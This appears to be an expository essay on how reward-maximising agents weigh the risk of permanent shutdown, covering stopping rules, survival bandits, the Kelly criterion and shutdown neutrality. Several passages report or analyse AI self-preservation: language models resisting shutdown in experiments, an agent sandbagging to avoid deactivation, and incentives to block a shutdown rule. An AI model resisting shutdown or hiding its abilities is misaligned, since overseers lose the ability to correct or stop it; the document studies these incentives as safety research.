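The calculation for version B is correct. If the agent never committed a violation, using the new method in 405 episodes would earn it an extra 202.5. The possibility of shutdown reduces this by 108.3 on average, which leaves a gain of about 94. The reduction is this small because shutdown can only happen late, after the agent has earned at least 595. Still, about 24% of agents following this plan finish with less than the 1,000 they could have earned for certain.

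Models of much larger decisions give similar answers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a society that can use AI to raise consumption by an illustrative 10% a year, at an equally illustrative 1% annual risk of human extinction. The stopping rule again compares the gain with the hazard times the value of what would be lost. If utility is logarithmic in consumption, the best plan is to continue for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility levels off faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the best plan accepts a 4% chance of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, society should not start in either case. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports similar limits for a risk taken only once, at 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with more risk aversion.

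By the same rule, a society whose utility was proportional to consumption would never stop, because each further year raises expected consumption proportionally more than the extinction risk lowers it. Expected utility would keep rising even as extinction became almost certain. This is the best argument against treating the one-in-three figure as harmless, because an agent that maximises expected reward will accept any risk of ruin short of certainty if the gain is large enough.

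The same kind of objective can also make an agent too cautious. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated spacecraft to dock using a method that treats each violation as a chance of losing all later reward. The speed limit tightened near the dock, where the spacecraft was most likely to break it. Hovering nearby was safe and still earned reward. With a 30% chance of termination per step at the dock, docking would have to earn about 43 times as much reward per step as hovering to be worthwhile.

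The agents hovered. On one simulated platform, they complied with the constraints 99.4% of the time but never docked. When Arora and colleagues added a separate signal for success that the risk of termination didn't reduce, the agents docked successfully in about 91% of episodes and complied 98.8% of the time. Hovering was optimal for the designers' original objective, just as gambling is in version B.

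If a one-in-three chance of shutdown is unacceptable, shutdown must involve some loss that the reward leaves out. The violation might injure someone, or the operator might have to replace the agent. The agent doesn't bear these losses, which is a problem of limited liability. A designer can include them in the reward as a penalty C for a violation, which changes the condition in version B to V < 498.5 − C. With a penalty of 250, the agent would use the new method only in its last 222 episodes, and its chance of shutdown would fall to about 20%. With a penalty of 498.5 or more, it would never use the method.

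But the designer has to know C, and a penalty chosen for one method may not be enough for another. If the new method earned 2 instead of 1.5, an agent facing the same penalty of 250 would use it in its last 559 episodes and have a 43% chance of being shut down.

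## Does the threat of shutdown make an agent careful or reckless?

The threat of shutdown can make an agent either careful or reckless, depending on how much future reward it stands to lose and how much of any loss it would bear itself. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyze this for an agent with a reserve, as in the survival bandit problem, but their agent knows the odds and can plan ahead.

### Two opposite effects of a small reserve

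The agent has a reserve b and a fixed number of rounds, and the reward R in each round raises or lowers the reserve. Since the reserve can't go below zero, an agent with 10 units that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. What it experiences is the clipped reward,

max(−b, R).

Economists call this limited liability. A shareholder can lose the whole investment when a company fails, but doesn't owe the rest of its debts.

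The agent maximises its expected total of clipped rewards and has no built-in preference for risk or caution. An action's value is the expected clipped reward in this round plus the expected value of later rounds, which count only if the reserve stays above zero. The clipped reward encourages risk because it ignores any loss beyond the reserve, while the value of later rounds encourages caution because an agent that exhausts its reserve gets nothing from them.

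Version B has the same two parts, although its agent has no reserve and a violation doesn't take away reward already earned. The immediate gain from the new method stays the same throughout the agent's life, but the future reward at risk shrinks towards the end.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove when each of three patterns appears. With a large reserve, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward, as though shutdown were impossible. A reserve of nM is large enough if n rounds remain and no reward or loss exceeds M.

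With a small reserve and many rounds left, the agent picks the action most likely to keep it going. This is certain to happen if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

Here β is the safest action's advantage in survival probability over the alternatives, and ε is the largest amount of clipped reward the agent could give up by choosing it. The terms v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of the remaining rounds across the reserves a surviving agent might have. If ε is 8.5, v_max is 700 and v_min is 660, the safest action needs an advantage of about 7 percentage points. If a longer run raises both values by 700, about 3.5 points are enough.

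When its reserve is small and few rounds remain, the agent picks the action with the largest upside, meaning the action's average reward with every loss counted as zero. In the last round, the agent is certain to do this if any loss would exhaust the reserve and that action's upside exceeds every other action's by at least b.

### An assistant with an impatient user

The paper's running example is an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation when accumulated satisfaction runs out. A very dissatisfied user counts as −100, a dissatisfied one as −20, a neutral one as 1 and a satisfied one as 10. The assistant has three options:

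- Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, for an average of 1.
- A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

The table shows each option's expected clipped reward in the last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the figures for a reserve of 10, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

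| Reserve | Ask for detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 or more | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The extreme answer is best at any reserve below 50. The upside condition guarantees this only up to a reserve of 0.5, so gambling can be optimal well beyond the range the theorem covers. With a reserve of 20 or less, a bad outcome from either answer would end the conversation. The extreme answer is less likely to have a bad outcome, so it is also more likely than the moderate one to keep the conversation going.

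If many rounds remain and reserves are low, the assistant does better by asking for detail, which can't end the conversation. It builds up satisfaction one unit at a time and switches to moderate answers somewhere above 20. In the paper's calculations, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer when the horizon lengthens from 100 rounds to 200. Chen's agents also gambled close to a catastrophe, but only where safe play led into it, whereas this assistant gambles in the last round even though it has a perfectly safe option.

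### What five language models chose

In an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave a similar choice to five language models, all now old. The model starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops when the money runs out. They asked each model which coin it would flip first in a three-round game and in a ten-round game.

The golden coin pays nothing on average, but a player with $1 can lose only $1. In the three-round game, flipping it first gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin, but in the ten-round game the silver coin is better.

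When prompted to compute for as long as they needed, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose silver in both games. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also chose silver in both.

This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. The researchers say they did not aim for statistically significant results, and they publish only one answer per model and prompt. In its reasoning for the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro also mistakenly counts the full $10 loss, although the player has only $1. The same method would have favoured silver in the three-round game, so the model's two choices don't show that it weighed the number of rounds correctly. The money was also imaginary, and losing would have ended the game but not shut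 down the model itself.

### Why a heavier penalty may not work

Suppose the assistant's owner does bear the full loss. In the last round, the owner would want the moderate answer, which is worth 7 on average, but an assistant with a reserve of 10 gives the extreme one, which is worth 4.5 to the owner. Counting a very dissatisfied user as −1,000 instead of −100 would not prevent this, because the assistant would still lose only its 10 units, and the extreme answer would still be worth 9 to it.

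Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner should reward an alternative action instead. Their proof requires an action that shares no possible outcomes with the one to be avoided. Asking for detail qualifies, because only that action leaves the user neutral. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make asking the assistant's best choice in the last round. A bonus for satisfied users would mostly reward the extreme answer. If every other action shares a possible outcome with the dangerous one, the paper offers no guarantee that any bonus will work.

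On the original figures, asking for detail is worth only 1 to the owner, less than the extreme answer. The bonus therefore helps only if the owner's actual loss from a very dissatisfied user is more than 170.

The failure of penalties also depends on clipping. Clipping is realistic when the reward is money or a user's patience. But when the reward is a number in a training program, the designer can subtract the whole penalty in the final step, even if the total becomes negative. An agent that maximises that total will take the penalty into account, which is why a penalty of 250 reduced the chance of shutdown in version B.

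### An agent that plans less far ahead than its owner

The owner and the agent can also favor different actions because they plan over different lengths of time. The agent may plan over a short period because its designer chose one, or because longer plans take too much computation. In the coin game, an agent that planned only three rounds ahead would flip the golden coin at the start of a ten-round game.

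In version B, too, an agent that never looked more than 405 episodes ahead would always act as though it were near the end of its life. It would use the new method in every episode, which raises its chance of shutdown from 33% to 63%.

The obvious fix is a longer planning horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current plan divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. Halving that advantage roughly doubles the number of extra rounds needed.

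### When shutdown is an escape

So far, the agent has expected to gain from carrying on. Suppose instead that it loses 1 unit per step and receives 100 for finishing its task. Finishing is worth 20 with 80 steps left but −50 with 150 steps left, so in the second case the agent does better if it is shut down immediately, which is worth zero. A shutdown penalty of more than 50 would make finishing the better option, but the penalty needed grows with the number of steps left.

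When a violation triggers shutdown, negative rewards give the agent an incentive to break the rule. Suppose that, in version B, the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for each completed episode and leaves shutdown at zero. The known method would total −1,000 over the agent's life, and always using the new one would average about −316. A deliberate violation in the first episode would score zero, higher than either.

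Martin and colleagues' theorems on agents that seek or avoid death use the same arithmetic. They represent death as the probability missing when the agent's probabilities for everything it might observe next add up to less than 1. An agent that maximises expected reward treats this missing probability as a state with zero reward, so death has a value of zero even if the designer never specifies a value for it.

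Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safeguard, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

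Their results also suggest that an agent can come to take the threat less seriously as it learns. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never observe the contrary evidence, which would be its own death. Its estimate of the risk on the path it is following therefore tends to zero, whatever the true risk. For example, suppose an agent initially thinks a method is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1% risk of death per use. After surviving 500 uses, it will be over 99% sure that the method is safe, even if it isn't.

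### Deterrence or neutrality?

If an agent expects positive reward, a designer could make it more cautious by making it value its future more. The agent in version B would then wait longer before taking risks. But a large continuation value also gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown by other means. In the first episode, it would lose about 1,000 units of reward by violating the rule. It could keep them by obeying the rule or by making sure that a violation didn't lead to shutdown, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) finds, in a related model, that a misaligned agent may hide its abilities so that it isn't deactivated.

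The designer could try to reward the agent for being shut down, so that it gained nothing by carrying on. The reward would have to be exactly right, because too small a reward would leave the agent a reason to resist shutdown and too large a reward would make it seek shutdown. In version B, with only the known method in use, the right reward would start at about 1,000 and fall by 1 each episode.

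Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one, however good or bad either is. Thornley derives from this and some further conditions what he calls neutrality, meaning the agent never gives up anything to make one run length more likely than another.

Thornley's example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the other two, for an average of 1.8. An ordinary maximiser would resist. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one paperclip and resisting yields none. If shutdown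 comes late, allowing it yields three and resisting yields two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it.

The same reasoning makes the agent reckless, as Thornley shows with a second example. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It has a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards if it works and a 99% chance if it steals, and if it survives it earns another $100. On average, working earns $100 and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down afterwards, so the neutral agent steals.

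In version B, a neutral agent would use the new method from the first episode, because the method earns more for any given length of life. In version A, it would run the trial even if p were 90%. (This assumes that the agent gives every run length some probability whatever it does, which Thornley expects of any competent agent.)

Thornley gives three replies. The first is that any method will sometimes produce bad choices if it doesn't make an agent want exactly what people want. The second is that the harm is limited because the agent lets people shut it down. The third is that its owners can then retrain it to dislike stealing itself, after which it will choose to work. Retraining helps much less when the first violation leads to permanent shutdown. A successor might be trained to avoid the same violation, but the original agent can't be, and the violation has already happened. The designer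 would have to make the agent averse to violations before deployment, since the threat of shutdown won't make it averse to them.

An agent that is neutral about shutdown can still be careful to avoid other endings. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. In one example, a neutral rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of earning 4 units before a scheduled shutdown and a 50% chance of earning nothing, or wait for a gap and earn 3 units for certain. The run has the same length either way, so the robot compares expected earnings and waits, because 3 units is more than the 2 it would expect from crossing at once. The delivery robot from the introduction could therefore be neutral about shutdown and still avoid the crowd.

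In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality sacrifices too much. In grid puzzles that Cullen and colleagues used to train such agents, an agent can press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Thornley points out that neutral agents can still invest. For example, an agent that can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 in the next step, with a small chance of shutdown in between, can be trained to wait for the $3. Both are right, because a neutral agent can plan for a long life but won't give anything up to delay shutdown.

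### Can an agent value its future and still accept shutdown?

Others reply that an agent may value continuing to run only because its work helps someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

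For example, suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. Proposing the action is worth 8, because the human blocks it when it is harmful. Even if the human decides wrongly 30% of the time, proposing is still worth 4.4. The advantage disappears when the error rate reaches one third.

The robot's uncertainty is essential, because if it were sure that the action was worth 10, any chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

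Thorstad uses a similar argument against the claim that capable agents will generally resist shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will take it into account. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models putting their task first. Thorstad notes that none of the tasks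 involved significant harm.

The off-switch argument is harder to apply when shutdown is permanent and automatic. Suppose the robot in the example also expects its later work to be worth 100. A human who chose correctly would let it carry on even if this action were harmful, since 100 − 20 is more than zero. Under a fixed rule that blocked any harmful action and permanently shut the robot down, the outcome would average 0.8 × 110 = 88, compared with 104 if the robot could bypass the rule. The robot would have reason to accept the rule only if it took a violation as a sign that its later work would be worth much less than it expected.

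## What does the Kelly criterion recommend, and what is the agent staking?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favourable bet. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and gamblers and investors use it to grow their money without going broke. An agent that is permanently shut down after its first violation also has to avoid ruin, but unlike Kelly's gambler, it often can't choose how much to risk.

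### The rule for an even-money bet

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a gambler can bet on heads at even money. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every toss. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run, the share of wins is close to p, so the logarithm of wealth grows per toss by about

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

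This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single toss. It is largest where its slope is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), or

f = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.6, the gambler should stake 20% of current wealth each time, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% per toss. If p is one half or less, the gambler should stake nothing.

A gambler who maximises expected wealth would instead stake everything, because one toss multiplies expected wealth by 1 + (2p − 1)f, which rises with f. The first loss would then ruin the gambler. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, a paper on how biological lineages spread their risks, describes this as Kelly's first insight. At p = 0.6, the chance of surviving ten all-in tosses is 0.6%. The table shows what happens to $1 over 100 tosses of the same coin.

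| Stake per toss | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 60% | $83,500 | $0.0002 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

Growth turns negative above a stake of about 39%, nearly twice the Kelly fraction, although every toss is still favourable. At a 40% stake, a win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 84% of the original money, and wins aren't frequent enough to make up for this. The mean keeps rising because a few gamblers become enormously rich. After 100 all-in tosses, the chance of having any money left is less than 1 in 10^22, but a gambler who wins them all has about $10^30.

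### What counts as wealth for an agent?

Wealth could mean the agent's capacity to keep operating. Shutdown would then reduce its wealth to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any positive probability of shutdown makes the expected logarithm minus infinity too. In version A, the agent would refuse the trial at every p above zero, and in version B it would never use the new method, even if that method earned a million times as much as the known one.

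The Kelly criterion gives a clear instruction if the agent has an alternative with no risk of shutdown. If it doesn't, every action scores minus infinity, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of shutdown to a coin flip. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that there is typically some small chance of breaking the system, which suggests that agents would usually be in this situation.

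A designer could try to rescue the ranking by replacing zero with a tiny amount ε. An action with shutdown probability q that otherwise leaves wealth W then scores

(1 − q) log W + q log ε.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the second term dominates, so the agent ranks actions by their probability of shutdown and uses W only to break ties. It would give up any amount of reward to reduce that probability from 1.1 in a billion to 1 in a billion. This ranking is usable, but it minimises the risk of ruin, and the growth rate that motivated Kelly has almost no effect on it.

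Wealth could instead be the reward the agent has already banked, which it keeps after a violation. If it is shut down with 600 banked, the logarithm of its total is finite, so the prohibition on risk disappears. In version B, an agent that maximised the expected logarithm of its lifetime reward would use the new method for about its last 320 episodes and have a 27% chance of shutdown, not far below the 33% for an agent that maximises expected reward.

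In version A, this definition makes the agent delay the trial. A violation in the first episode would leave the agent with a total of zero, so it would refuse any risk then. With 1 point banked, it would accept a risk of up to 1.2%, and with 500 banked, up to 6%. If p is 5%, the best time for the trial is after about 625 safe episodes, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward should run it at once. The agent waits only because the logarithm is so steep at small totals. If the designer credited it with a million points at the start, the logarithm would be nearly a straight line over the relevant range, and the agent would run the trial immediately.

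Kelly's rule is most useful when an agent can limit its losses to a fraction of what it has. An agent with a reserve might spend 20% of it on an untested supplier, and an operator with many copies of an agent might risk a few of them. Under permanent shutdown, an agent can usually stake only nothing or everything. A Kelly gambler restricted to those two stakes would not bet on the 60% coin.

Ordinary caution also doesn't reduce the agent's stake in Kelly's sense. A delivery robot that slows down in a crowd lowers the probability of a violation, but a violation would still shut it down permanently. The Kelly fraction determines how much a bettor would lose, without changing the probability of losing.

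### Smaller stakes and limits on losses

Gamblers who accept Kelly's argument usually stake less than the formula recommends. Under fractional Kelly, they stake a fixed share of that amount, such as half. At p = 0.6, half Kelly means staking 10% of the bankroll, which gives about three quarters of full Kelly's growth rate.

Staking less also protects against overconfidence. Suppose the gambler believes that p is 0.6 but it is actually 0.55. The Kelly stake for 0.6, which is 20%, then produces no growth, while half Kelly, 10%, is the correct stake for 0.55. An agent that has to learn its probabilities from experience will often make errors of this size.

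Full Kelly can also cause very large temporary losses. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it otherwise. This resembles many risky methods, which usually work but occasionally fail badly. The Kelly stake is 67% of wealth, but the expected maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a previous peak, is about 90%. Limiting the expected drawdown to 20% reduces the stake to about 10% of wealth.

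Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, put a limit on the probability of a large loss. The gambler maximises growth, subject to a probability of at most β that wealth ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value. This constraint is hard to handle directly, so they replace it with a stricter one that a computer can solve efficiently. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) gives the condition, where R is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth:

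E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, with λ = log β / log α.

If the condition holds, wealth raised to the power −λ does not rise on average. For wealth to fall to α, that quantity would have to rise from 1 to 1/β. A positive quantity that does not rise on average rises from 1 to 1/β with probability at most β.

Suppose the gambler with the 60% coin will tolerate a 10% chance of ever losing half the starting money. Then λ is about 3.3, the largest permitted stake is about 9.3%, and typical growth falls from 2.0% to 1.4% per toss. The full Kelly stake of 20% satisfies the condition only up to λ = 1, so the guarantee is weaker: the chance of ever losing half is at most 50%. In simulations, Busseti and colleagues found that their bound was reasonably close to the true risk and that their bets produced faster growth than fractional Kelly bets with the same risk.

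The limit applies to the whole run, which is what an agent facing permanent shutdown needs. The original constraint would allow a small chance of losing everything, as long as the total probability stayed below β. But the solvable version forbids any such chance, because an outcome with R = 0 makes R^(−λ) infinite in the stricter condition. The objective would rule it out too, since it is still expected log wealth, and any chance of total loss makes that minus infinity.

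*Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (Long, 2026) considers a gambler who bets under a risk limit on a single event with several possible outcomes, such as a horse race, when the bookmaker's prices add up to more than 1. Long proves that, under a uniqueness condition on the unconstrained problem, a tighter limit reduces how much the gambler stakes but doesn't change which outcomes the gambler backs. An agent choosing whether to try a dangerous method once couldn't respond this way, because it would have no way to make its stake smaller.

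### What if shutdown has a finite value?

The most direct fix is to give shutdown a small positive value instead of zero. Suppose the agent in version A may run its trial in the first episode. If the designer counts a violation there as a lifetime total of 1, the agent would accept a risk of up to 1.2%. If the designer counts it as one millionth, the limit falls to 0.4%. Changing this value by a factor of a million changes the limit only by a factor of three, because logarithms grow slowly. The designer still has to justify the value, just as with a penalty C added to expected reward.

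A more systematic repair is to change the objective. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* studies a family of objectives with one parameter, β (unrelated to the probability limit above). For β other than zero, the gambler maximises

(1/β) log E[W^β],

where W is the factor by which wealth grows. At β = 1, this is equivalent to maximising expected wealth. As β approaches zero, it becomes the Kelly criterion, and negative values are more cautious still.

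For any β above zero, an outcome with zero wealth adds nothing to the expectation, so the log-zero problem starts at β = 0, which is the Kelly criterion. The table shows the largest p the agent would accept for a trial in the first episode of version A, with W as lifetime reward.

| β | Largest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (expected reward) | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% |
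| 0 (Kelly) | 0% |

A designer can thus obtain any limit between zero and 9.1% by choosing β. The mathematics doesn't determine which value is right.

Developers have used this family to train language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose copies work together as an organisation, with a chief executive that hires up to eight specialists. They wanted the agents to avoid ruin in long-horizon trading tasks. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a score called an advantage. Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

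Under the Kelly criterion, the advantage is an attempt's log return minus the group's average. A single ruined attempt would have an advantage of minus infinity, which no training algorithm can use. Zarov and colleagues instead use

A = (1/β)(X^β / m − 1),

where X is the factor by which the attempt multiplied its wealth, and m is the average of X^β over the group. The advantage can't fall below −1/β. They set β to 0.2582, which gives a floor of about −3.87, the same as that of a common training method called GRPO with groups of 16.

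The new advantages rank attempts much as the Kelly criterion would, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for GRPO. These figures compare how the methods score the same attempts, so they don't measure how often the trained agents go broke. The method also requires repeatable attempts, which permanent shutdown rules out.

### When a boundary makes the best stake larger

Zhang and colleagues, whose investor must stop when wealth falls to a threshold, also use a finite value for stopping. The investor is left with a residual amount that is below the threshold but above zero. Without the threshold, the Kelly stake in their main example is 10%, since p = 0.55 and the bets are at even money. The threshold changes the expected log of final wealth by

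−cP − mR.

Here P is the probability of hitting the threshold before the end, and c is the logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the residual amount, so cP is the expected loss from the drop itself. R is the expected time lost to stopping early, and m is the growth rate, so mR is the growth the investor misses. Raising the stake increases both P and R, which is why the best stake is below the Kelly fraction.

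Over long horizons, the missed growth matters more than the drop because it keeps accumulating, while the drop happens only once. The best stake therefore approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the residual amount. This limit is about 6.8% for an investor who starts with about 2.7 times the threshold, and about 8.3% for one who starts with 7.4 times the threshold. If the drop is severe, the best stake first falls as the horizon lengthens and then partly recovers.

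These results assume that wealth moves continuously and so reaches the threshold exactly. If wealth moves in jumps, the best stake can exceed the Kelly fraction, but only when wealth can jump below the residual amount. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 100 and a residual amount of 90. An investor with 105 who stakes about 22% and loses would have about 82, but receives 90 under the stopping rule. The investor therefore gains from being stopped and has a reason to gamble, much like the assistant with a small reserve.

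Since a violation is a sudden event, an agent under a shutdown rule is closer to the case with jumps. A designer who gives shutdown a finite value therefore has to set it below the value of the worst outcome that doesn't trigger shutdown. Otherwise the finite value will reward violations. Zhang and colleagues assume that the investor fixes the stake in advance, whereas an agent could reduce its stake as it approached the threshold.

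### Why maximise growth at all?

In a 1971 paper, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the economist Paul Samuelson agrees that over a long series of bets, a Kelly gambler is virtually certain to finish richer than one who follows another fixed strategy. He rejects the conclusion that everyone should bet this way, because a small chance of a very different result may matter more to some people than being ahead almost every time.

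For example, the best stake on the 60% coin is 38% for someone who maximises the expected square root of wealth and 10% for someone who minimises the expected value of 1/wealth. These stakes don't depend on how many tosses remain. For preferences of this type, Samuelson shows that the Kelly strategy is never optimal and doesn't become a good approximation as the series gets longer.

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain where the difference comes from (this is Larry Samuelson, a different economist). When wealth multiplies over a long period, a few unlikely histories can dominate expected utility because their results are so extreme. For investors with this type of preference, called constant relative risk aversion, one frequency of good and bad outcomes determines the best choice, and they act like Kelly gamblers who expect that frequency. In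 the coin example, the bolder gambler bets as though heads came up 69% of the time, and the more cautious one as though it came up 55% of the time, although both know the true figure is 60%.

Eden and colleagues show that appealing to "the long run" isn't enough to decide whether people should care so much about unlikely events, though they take no position on that question themselves. A longer run makes unusual frequencies rarer, but it also makes their consequences more extreme.

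One participant in an online discussion, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, made a similar point. They observed that a gambler who wants only to maximise expected money will stake everything on each of 100 tosses in a row, almost certainly go broke, and still not regret the decision. They added that nobody really values money this way. Another participant objected that gamblers play for a limited time, and said that in a coin game with 300 rounds and a cap on winnings, the exact solution often differs greatly from the Kelly stake.

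Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, reconcile the two sides for a finite number of bets. Their gambler chooses a target rate of return and maximises the probability of reaching it. The best strategy mixes betting according to the true probabilities, as Kelly advised, with betting according to the bookmaker's odds, which carries no risk. They show that someone with constant relative risk aversion would bet the same way. Choosing a target therefore amounts to choosing an attitude to risk, and Kelly's rule corresponds to one such choice.

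### The argument from time averages

The physicist Ole Peters defends growth maximisation without appealing to preferences. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), he calculates how one gambler's wealth grows over time, instead of averaging over many gamblers at one moment. For gambles that multiply wealth, the result has the same formula as maximising expected log wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) proposes that decision theory in general should start by assuming that people optimise what happens to their wealth over time, which in many cases removes the need for utility functions.

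This approach is known as ergodicity economics, and one experiment supports it as a description of behaviour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that people chose roughly as if they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it, as Peters's argument predicts. The experiment doesn't show that people ought to choose this way.

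In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), a mathematical economist complains that Peters never defines the economic problem. The author infers from Peters's writing that ergodicity economics prescribes maximising an investment's growth rate. On that reading, Samuelson's objection still applies, because someone who prefers a different balance of risk and reward hasn't made a mistake about time.

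The argument has two further problems for an agent that faces permanent shutdown. First, rewards in the worked case add up instead of multiplying, so without shutdown the time-average argument would recommend maximising average reward, not its logarithm.

With shutdown, the time average often fails to distinguish between options. Over an endless life, any constant risk per episode brings the average to zero, as it did for the delivery robot, whether the risk is one in a billion or one half. This is much like the log-zero problem. A one-off risk instead leaves the average uncertain. If the agent in version A had an endless life, its average after the trial would be zero with probability p and either 1 or 1.5 otherwise. To weigh these possibilities, the agent still needs an expectation over parallel runs or some other rule for combining them.

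### What trained agents do with a growing balance

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learning agent makes the mistake of maximising expected wealth. Their agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40%. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% per toss, but typical wealth falls by about 5% per toss, because one win and one loss leave 90% of the money. The Kelly criterion recommends staking 25%.

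The researchers trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 100,000 episodes, then ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. One agent's reward was its ordinary gains and losses, and another's was the change in the logarithm of its wealth. A third received a transformed reward that the researchers' algorithm had derived from a recorded series of returns, without being given the logarithm as the correct transformation.

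| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gains and losses | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The ordinary agent did worse even on the mean, which it was supposed to maximise, because 100 runs are too few to include the rare runs that make its mean large. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. An agent that always staked 25% would have a median of about 50,000, so the agent trained on log wealth had probably not found the best stake. In some training runs with transformed rewards, agents got stuck staking nothing.

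The researchers also tried the learned transformation on two simulated control tasks, with five runs each. In one, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends if the pole falls. They trained agents for 100 steps at a time, then tested them for 200 steps with a pole twice as long. The transformation improved results slightly. In the other task, a robot arm has to reach a target. When the researchers lengthened part of the arm for the test, only the agent with the transformation still succeeded.

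These results show that changing the reward can make a standard algorithm choose a more sensible stake. They are less informative about permanent shutdown, because neither task includes it. In the coin game, even an agent that stakes everything loses at most 40% of its wealth per toss, so its wealth never reaches zero and the logarithm is always finite. In the pole task, a fall ends the episode, but the agent then starts another.

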